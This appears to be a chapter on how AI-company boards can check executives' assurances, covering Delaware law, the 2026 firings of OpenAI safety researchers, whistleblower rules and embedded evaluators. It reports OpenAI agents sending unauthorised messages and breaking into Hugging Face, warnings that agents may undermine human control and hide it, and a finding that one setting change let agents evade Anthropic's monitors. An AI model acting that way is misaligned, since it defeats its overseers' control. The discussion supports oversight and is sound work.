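In the spring of 2019, during OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Altman agreed to this demand.

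In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman does not remember this.

Anyone with the contract can check whether it contained the provision, but the contract doesn't show what Altman said about the provision. The public evidence about that conversation comes mainly from Amodei, who left the next year to start a competitor. The colleague would be a better witness, particularly if they have no stake in either company.

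People could also disagree about how far the provision broke the original assurance. OpenAI could stop competing with another project and help it without merging, so Microsoft's veto did not cancel the promise outright. Amodei still said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." Altman could reasonably have disagreed with that judgement, but if he denied that the provision was in the text, that denial was not reasonable.

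A director who had heard the assurance in the spring would have needed to check it again in June. She should ask for the version the parties are about to sign, marked to show every change since the draft she was told about. It also helps to ask the company's lawyer in writing whether any term would let Microsoft stop OpenAI from keeping the promise. That question is better than asking whether the clause is still in the charter, because a contract can make part of the charter unusable without changing it.

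### A disputed vote

Formal records can be disputed. When OpenAI set up its first for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company that limited what investors could earn, Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that the terms severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, and he voted against the plan, according to notes from the time. A lawyer for the board said a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes list Karnofsky as abstaining, apparently without his consent.

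OpenAI disputes that he voted no. It says that several employees recall him abstaining, and it has produced the minutes.

Minutes are usually good evidence because someone writes them soon after the meeting and the directors approve them. Here they can't settle the question, since their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are separate evidence, but they are years old and come from people connected to the company. The notes date from the time, although a note-taker can mishear a vote. Karnofsky's words could mean either a vote against or a refusal to vote, so both sides may be honestly reporting what they heard.

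If an earlier draft of the minutes listed a vote against and somebody changed it after the lawyer's remark, that would strongly support the notes. If Karnofsky read the final minutes and approved them without comment, OpenAI's version would be more credible. His vote did not stop the plan, but how it was recorded matters to later readers of the minutes, because an abstention gives them less reason than a vote against to ask what was wrong with the deal.

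A director can protect herself with little effort by asking for a roll call, emailing her vote and reasons to the whole board the same day, and reading the draft minutes before approving them. Under Delaware law, a recorded dissent protects a director in at least one setting. If she opposes an unlawful dividend, she can escape liability for it by having her dissent entered in the minutes.

### Inspection rights and the duty to follow up

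Toner was entitled to ask. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist business court that hears such cases quickly. The company then has to prove that her purpose is improper. Stockholders have a much narrower right and must justify their requests.

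In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court described a director's access to information as "essentially unfettered" and held that it normally extends to advice from the company's lawyers. The company can withhold that advice in a few situations, for example after the director and the board have openly become adversaries. A director who expects a conflict should therefore ask for records early.

The right to inspect records belongs to directors and covers the corporation on whose board they sit. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so their access depends on the Trust's terms, but the directors they elect have the full right. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are directors only of OpenAI's nonprofit, while the business presumably holds most of the records about models. To see those records, they may have to rely on OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general or on the nonprofit's power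 over the business, whose directors it appoints.

Under Delaware law, directors don't have to check everything an officer tells them. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on an officer's report about something within that officer's competence. It would very probably have protected a director who believed Altman in December 2022. Protection is less certain for a director who kept relying on his word alone after Toner's discovery.

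*Caremark* (1996) arose from a health-care company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. In later cases, Delaware's courts settled on two ways directors can fail in this duty: making no real attempt to set up such a system, or having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most of these claims fail.

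*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the decision most relevant to a safety board. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes had no record of managers passing these on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with routine regulations and that managers discussed operations with the directors, but the court held that this did not amount to board oversight of a risk essential to the business.

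Model safety is at least as central to an AI company as food safety is to Blue Bell, but courts apply the duty of oversight most readily when a company has broken the law, and they are wary of punishing directors for ordinary business risks. In December 2022, the requirement to go through OpenAI's review panel came mostly from the company's own rules. California's SB 53 has since made it unlawful for a large developer to disregard its published safety framework, so a board that ignores signs of missing approvals today would be in a worse legal position.

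Executives have a related duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for warning signs within their own area and report them upwards. If Altman knew about the India test when he briefed the board, his silence would be hard to reconcile with that standard, although the court issued its decision a month after the meeting. He would argue in his defence that the matter had not seemed serious enough to report.

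Enforcement is also difficult because OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders to sue its directors, which leaves the job mainly to attorneys general. In the 2026 trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept a chief executive's failure to give it complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reported that Elon Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and that he based his opinion on facts they asked him to assume. His view is still conventional. According to McCauley's evidence that day, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts has been warned, and she wrote to her colleagues at the time that they should increase their scrutiny.

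### Making checks routine

Toner had to decide to ask. A board can instead arrange for the records to reach it whether or not anyone is suspicious.

One way to check an assurance is to let safety staff communicate directly with the directors. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes Toner calling the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company". OpenAI added another channel to its board in December 2023, the month after it reinstated Altman. According to The Edge Singapore, a team assessing severe risks would report monthly to the new Safety Advisory Group, which would send recommendations to both Altman and the board. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that directors could hold back a model even if management thought it safe.

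If this arrangement had existed a year earlier, the directors might already have had the panel's view of the GPT-4 features when Altman described it. But they would still have depended on people whom management could promote or dismiss. To address a similar weakness in financial reporting, American law requires a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, to appoint the outside auditor and set the fee. A safety board could likewise approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of whoever leads safety reviews, and meet that person regularly without other executives present.

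Written sign-offs make the reports easier to check, especially if they list each feature covered and anyone who disagreed. If a feature does not need a review, someone should sign that decision too and give the reason. With such a record, OpenAI could have looked up whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval when confusion arose later.

A sign-off is more effective when nobody can release a model without it. OpenAI could require a valid approval before its systems, or a partner's, will run a new model for outside users. Microsoft's engineers would then have encountered this requirement before the test in India began. This kind of lock can delay an urgent repair, so the company would need an emergency exception that automatically notifies the board.

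Directors can also inspect a random sample of releases. They should draw it from a list of the models and features that people outside the company are using, and look for the approval behind each. A sample of the approvals on file may reveal missing signatures or unmet conditions, but it will never include a release that skipped the process.

Suppose a company makes 40 releases in a year and four of them lack a valid approval. A director who picks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one release lacks approval, her chance falls to 25%. Sampling will therefore probably reveal repeated lapses but miss a single one like the India test. To catch a single lapse reliably, the company would have to match every release against an approval. Software could do most of the matching, and the directors could then sample its results and examine the releases it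 flags. Executives who know that any approval may be inspected also have a reason to get each one right.

None of this helps much if the directors cannot understand what they receive. Anyone could have asked Toner's question, but it takes some expertise to see that tests of a standard model may not cover a fine-tuned one, or that a panel approved an earlier version than the one now on sale. OpenAI called Kolter "an invaluable technical director" when it announced his appointment to its board. Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the SSC a second specialist.

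In his September 2026 statement, Christiano explained why he thought the committee's work was urgent. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and said these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that AI might fully automate AI research within several months or several years, and that current training methods could motivate AI agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done.

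If he is right, directors will have to check more than the executives' statements. A log is poor evidence about an agent that could have altered it, so the safety board would need records that the company's models cannot write to or delete. An annual audit would also be too slow for a company whose systems change substantially in a few months.

Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, but he said he was encouraged that the rest of the SSC, the board and the company's leaders were taking these issues seriously. Outsiders have no way to check this assurance about other people's sincerity, so by his own standard of externally verifiable behaviour they should give it little weight. He did not say what records he would be able to see or whether he would have staff to examine them.

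He urged developers to share evidence about risks and about how well their safeguards work. The SSC could do the same by publishing each year how many releases it checked against the company's records and how many of those lacked a valid approval.

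## Employees who can contradict a leader

A director who inspects records needs some idea of what to look for. Employees often know, because they ran the test or sat in the meeting where somebody decided to skip it. OpenAI's board learned of the India test from an employee, and could not have found it in a file of panel decisions.

Employees are especially useful when an assurance is true but incomplete. If an executive tells the board that a model passed its safety tests, the results may confirm this. A researcher who worked on the tests can add that her team had asked for two more weeks, or that the team tested an earlier version of the model. She can also be wrong, since she sees only part of the company and may not know that another team repeated the tests. A board should treat her report as a lead and check it against the records, as it would an executive's claim.

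Fear can quickly stop employees from telling the board that a leader's assurance is false. Suppose ten people know it is false, and each has a 20% chance of telling a director. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the board hears from any of them falls to 40%. If only three people know, the same change lowers that chance from 49% to 14%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration.

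An employee who wants to contradict a leader needs a channel to the board that the leader cannot monitor or block. Ilya Sutskever could send OpenAI's directors memos about Sam Altman in 2023 partly because he was a director himself, and most researchers have no such access. Employees also need to know beforehand what they may disclose and to whom, and to have some confidence that they will keep their jobs.

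### The "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and that he had signed. He approved the documents by signing them, but he may not have read every clause. Until OpenAI dropped the terms, the people best placed to contradict its leaders had a large financial reason to keep quiet.

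The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted employees to be free to criticise companies in public if they protected trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish someone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and pointed to its anonymous hotline.

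Platformer objected that the signatories offered few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, since readers could not check any specific accusation in it, but the signatories were complaining partly about confidentiality agreements. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, did make a specific claim to the press about the India test, and Microsoft eventually confirmed it. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth.

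Two months before the letter, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later blamed his firing on a memo about weak security that he had shared with the board, according to Hashim's *Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he was fired*. He also said that OpenAI had objected to a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure. The public never saw the records that could have settled the dispute, and a very similar one followed in 2026.

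### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack. Both men studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which was used in a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

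Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, as bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. The Information had reported in September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. The three denied leaking this news and said the article had damaged their work on getting companies to limit such designs. They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

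OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson had also told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which one of the company's research leaders praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation.

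| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account in October 2026 | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI told him in person that he was losing the job because of how he did it | Did not link the firings to METR | His messages to METR; any note of the dismissal meeting |
| Balesni's work with other companies | Directors and executives knew of it; he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | No specific answer | What he shared, and his managers' replies |
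| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting; she asked IT to remove it, later opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this within minutes | No specific answer | The IT request, the mail log and her message to the executive |
| The rules | The company was still developing them during the Hugging Face investigation | The policies were clear | Dated versions of each policy |
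| The motive | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | A breach of trust | The investigation file; how OpenAI treated others who did the same |

The researchers published a detailed, signed account but did not attach the messages that would support it. OpenAI has stated its conclusion without the findings behind it, and did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that Korbak received his explanation orally, so his account of the reason is hard to check, although others at the meeting could confirm or contradict it.

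Wang's account is the easiest to test, because three timestamps would show when she asked IT to end her access, when she opened the email and when she reported it. Dismissal looks harsh if the log shows that she opened one message and reported it within minutes, but OpenAI's description of a pattern becomes much more convincing if she opened dozens.

Both sides could be telling the truth about the rules. A company can have a clear written ban on sharing certain information while managers routinely allow exceptions, particularly during an emergency. In that case, the three researchers might have broken the policy in good faith. The SSC would then need to find out whether OpenAI had warned staff that it was about to enforce the rule more strictly.

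The evidence on motive is weak. All three had called for slower development or raised safety concerns on social media in September, so the timing looks suspicious. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition, so if signing it were enough to lose a job, OpenAI would have had many more people to dismiss. Work with outsiders is a more plausible common factor for Korbak and Balesni, but it does not explain Wang's dismissal. OpenAI could have had a good reason for one dismissal and a bad reason for another.

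### What the SSC did

News reports in the days after the letter mention no reply from the SSC or the other two bodies. OpenAI's management answered publicly through its spokespeople, its research leader and its corporate account on X. The SSC may have looked into the matter privately. Employment disputes involve personal information, so it would have good reasons not to publish everything it found.

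The dismissals mattered to the SSC because it was due to oversee the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak and Balesni were among the people who could have told it whether management's account was complete. OpenAI dismissed them about ten weeks after it disclosed the attack. The SSC can still interview them, but they are now outside the company and no longer have access to their files.

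Some of the information the committee needs may be easy to get. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, so Zico Kolter could ask his fellow directors whether that happened. The committee could then read the investigation file and interview the three researchers without their former managers present.

Even a short public statement would help. The SSC could say that it had read the file and whether the evidence supported the reasons OpenAI gave, without revealing the information at issue. If it reviewed the case without saying so, researchers still at OpenAI can't know that anyone independent looked at it, and they may reasonably decide to keep their next concern to themselves.

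The researchers also asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and set out clearly how employees may work with the auditors. OpenAI's research leader wrote in the memo that the company agreed with their recommendations. The request for clear rules would be the simplest to check, because it only requires finding out whether OpenAI has published them to its staff.

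### The case for confidentiality

A company could not operate if each employee decided alone what to tell outsiders. A researcher may think a technical detail is harmless even though someone else could combine it with others to steal a model or attack a server. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information OpenAI was investigating concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had reason to worry, even if the researchers trusted whoever received the information.

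The Hugging Face investigation shows another risk. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. If somebody had published the details of a break-in before the victim fixed the weakness, other attackers could have exploited the same weakness. An outside safety group might not know which victims were still exposed, and its own security might be poor.

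Leaks can also make a board's work harder. People write less down when they expect it to leak, which leaves directors with fewer records to check. Whoever leaks a document also chooses what to leave out, just as an executive can when briefing the board.

Korbak and colleagues wanted OpenAI to define clearly what staff could not disclose, so that staff would know when they were about to break the rules. They did not ask for a right to disclose whatever they liked. Balesni's defence is that he removed sensitive details, and all three complained that a leak had damaged their work.

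None of these arguments justifies keeping information from the safety board. Its members already have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so OpenAI could tell employees that they may share anything with the SSC. For an evaluator under contract, OpenAI could list the systems and documents that staff may discuss. Anything else would need written permission from a named person, who would have to reply within, say, two working days. An employee could appeal a refusal to the SSC. If OpenAI had followed these rules in September, Balesni would now have either written approvals or a much weaker case.

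Urgent work would still cause trouble, because an engineer responding to a cyberattack may need to send an evaluator a file within ten minutes. A sensible rule would let him send it and report doing so the same day, so that managers could object before this became a habit.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, namely employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of frontier models may not punish these employees for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the reported problem.

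The law covers a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee had told Helen Toner that the panel had approved only one feature of GPT-4, the missing approvals might not have qualified as a catastrophic danger, even under today's law. The employee would have a better claim if they also breached the company's published safety framework.

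It is also unclear whether the law protects a report made directly to the SSC. A director of OpenAI's business very probably counts as someone with authority over its employees. Most SSC members are directors of the business, but Kolter and Christiano are not.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting these dangers and violations. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them. Kolter should see the reports as well, under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. But three months is a long time in this industry. Only 17 days passed between the server crash at OpenAI in July 2026 and the company's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack.

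An employee who sues must show that her protected report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

The three researchers probably could not use these rules to defend sharing information with an outside group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on social media that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Nolan quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock added that the firings might still have been wrong, and that he would wait for more facts. If Balesni warned directors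 or executives about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 could protect that warning, though it would not protect what he sent to other companies. In their letter, the researchers argue that they were doing their jobs and do not claim to be whistleblowers.

European law goes further in one respect, because it can protect someone who goes public. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive can protect public disclosure if an earlier report brought no appropriate action, or if the person has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. In November 2025, the European Commission also opened an online channel for anonymous reports to its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. An OpenAI researcher in San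 Francisco could use the channel, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not help her in a dispute with an American employer.

In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of substantial dangers from AI even if the company had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and an employment contract could not take these rights away. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and promised that OpenAI would support state laws "until Congress acts", so Congress had passed no such rules by 9 September 2026. Federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report fraud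 against shareholders. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, this law could protect an employee who reports that the company misled investors about safety.

For now, an OpenAI employee with evidence that an assurance was false has the clearest protection if she takes it to California's Attorney General. His office sent the company an investigative subpoena the same week as the dismissals and has since sued the company.

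### Brockman and the super PAC

Employees can also pressure a leader openly, without reporting anything to the board. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates). The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*).

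OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the super PAC Leading the Future. In a February 2026 memo, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told staff that the company would not fund such groups, though employees could support whomever they liked. He told Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. Staff were not satisfied and questioned him at a meeting in May about the company's relationship with Leading the Future.

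In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, a Semafor article, Lovely (2026) reconstructed the dispute from a set of messages on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post titled *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. In the post, OpenAI described the Brockmans' support as personal and said that it did not direct the super PAC or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views.

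Four months later, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

OpenAI publicly treated the donations as one couple's private business while its chief strategy officer was trying to settle a dispute about them with staff. These positions are compatible, since a donation can be personal and still cause trouble at work. But an outsider who had read only the blog post would not have known how strongly employees objected, or that their objections might change what Brockman did.

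Lovely's headline attributes Brockman's retreat to employees, while Yildirim describes a wider backlash. Both probably contributed, and a "distraction" could easily mean complaints from staff. Internal messages can show that employees objected and how leaders answered, but it is much harder to tell from them whether Brockman would have changed his mind without outside criticism.

The messages are also of limited help in checking OpenAI's assurance that it did not direct the super PAC. A director would want to see any correspondence between Lehane's office and the group, but the people most likely to know about it work for Lehane.

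The employees who objected to the donations took much less risk than someone reporting a hidden safety problem would. Brockman's support was already public, so they could criticise it without revealing a secret, and many of them could do so together. If only three people know about a skipped test, an employee who reports it is easy to identify, and her other colleagues cannot support her until she has told them about it.

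## Outside evaluators with access to company systems and records

An outsider who can look through a company's systems may discover a skipped safety test without any employee having to report it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company should show the evaluator whatever its own staff see when they assess similar risks, and anything else she asks for unless it gives a specific reason to refuse.

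Ordinary outside testing involves much less access. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, the nonprofit could query the model remotely for ten working days. Otherwise it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary. Testing a nearly finished model can reveal little about earlier events inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it began during internal testing.

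METR tried the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like something else, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, so an executive who had told the board that the monitoring worked could have been honestly mistaken.

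### Pay, access, scope and redaction

METR, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI) and Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) took no payment for the assessments described here, but they still depend on the companies. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs the companies to grant it access in future. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, in its November report on Anthropic, noted that criticising redactions could affect this access. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

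An evaluator's access to records matters as much as who pays her. A document that managers prepared for her contains what they decided to tell her, while internal chat may include an engineer's complaint from the same week that a monitor keeps failing. If she can read both, she can notice when the document leaves something out. Companies have good reasons to hesitate, because chat also contains trade secrets and personal information, and she may learn things unrelated to her work. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company-owned devices and supervised rooms, and checking any notes they take away.

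Interviews help an outside evaluator find out what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues observe that employees may tell an evaluator about worries they have not raised with management. Interviews are less useful if managers choose the interviewees, or if staff think managers will learn what they said.

The company can also avoid unwelcome findings by limiting what evaluators may examine. If they may study only how a model behaved, they cannot report that managers ignored a warning about the model.

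Nearly every arrangement lets the company remove confidential information before publication. Charnock and colleagues would keep this right narrow: the evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected her conclusions. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, provided it has a limit. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. A company that could withdraw freely might let only the favourable reports appear, so a safety board should be wary of these clauses and at least insist on receiving the findings itself.

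### Three arrangements

| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR and Redwood: three people, six days on site | METR: the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Apollo Research: six people, four months. Transluce: six weeks. Also METR and Goodfire |
| Payment | None | None; free use of Anthropic's models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
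| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work | Scores for unreleased models; data on computing power, staffing and use of AI | Selected models, training records and tests; no access to Slack |
| Staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged | About 15 interviews | For Apollo, a list of approved employees; others after involving OpenAI |
| Scope | Agents' behaviour in one week that OpenAI chose | How much AI was speeding up research; Anthropic could refuse requests | Agreed separately with each group |
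| Main limit on the findings | Safeguards and OpenAI's own response were out of scope | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only within a narrow scope. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, and that the agreement covered only what the agents did and why. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another. The agents' unauthorised messages since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July fell outside the agreed week.

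Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI did answer their questions and provide a fuller set of transcripts when asked, and Greenblatt called its sharing of data an excellent precedent.

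OpenAI wrote its own report on the attack, drawing partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims. If an executive told the SSC that "independent experts investigated the incident", that would be true, but the directors would not have learned from those experts whether managers had responded properly to the warnings in May and June. A director should read the scope of the investigators' work before relying on such an assurance.

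METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems. Bot Mutiny noted that METR had not verified this. The SSC could therefore ask METR to repeat the attacks.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Dario Amodei had already said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators.

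OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

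The simplest test of the pledge is to compare these evaluators' access with an employee's. Employees can read OpenAI's Slack messages and the evaluators cannot, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact weeks before announcing these terms, so some employees may prefer not to have such a conversation.

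Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from gossip, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But if an employee tells Apollo that managers overrode a safety test, OpenAI decides whether to confirm it, and Apollo may not have access to the records that would prove it.

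The best evidence on the pledge comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes Transluce's access as privileged but "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce negotiated the agreement and hopes for a larger one in early 2027, so it has little reason to make OpenAI's terms sound worse than they are.

OpenAI replied that this is a beginning. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects "to deepen these relationships over time". The company added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said it was giving them "deep access" to highly sensitive tools and models that its own researchers rely on. Starting with a short pilot is reasonable, particularly when a mistake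 could expose a model to theft.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but wrote that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling promises under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. This looked to him like a retreat, though he hoped he was wrong.

OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised. It is less clear whether he has broken the promise, because neither NPR nor Mowshowitz reports a deadline for it. The SSC could ask him to set one and to specify which employees' access he had in mind, since many employees cannot see everything either. Directors could check, for example, a promise that by 31 March 2027 evaluators will be able to read the same documents and Slack channels as OpenAI's own safety researchers, and speak to any employee without telling management.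 If OpenAI considers part of that too risky, it can say which part and why.

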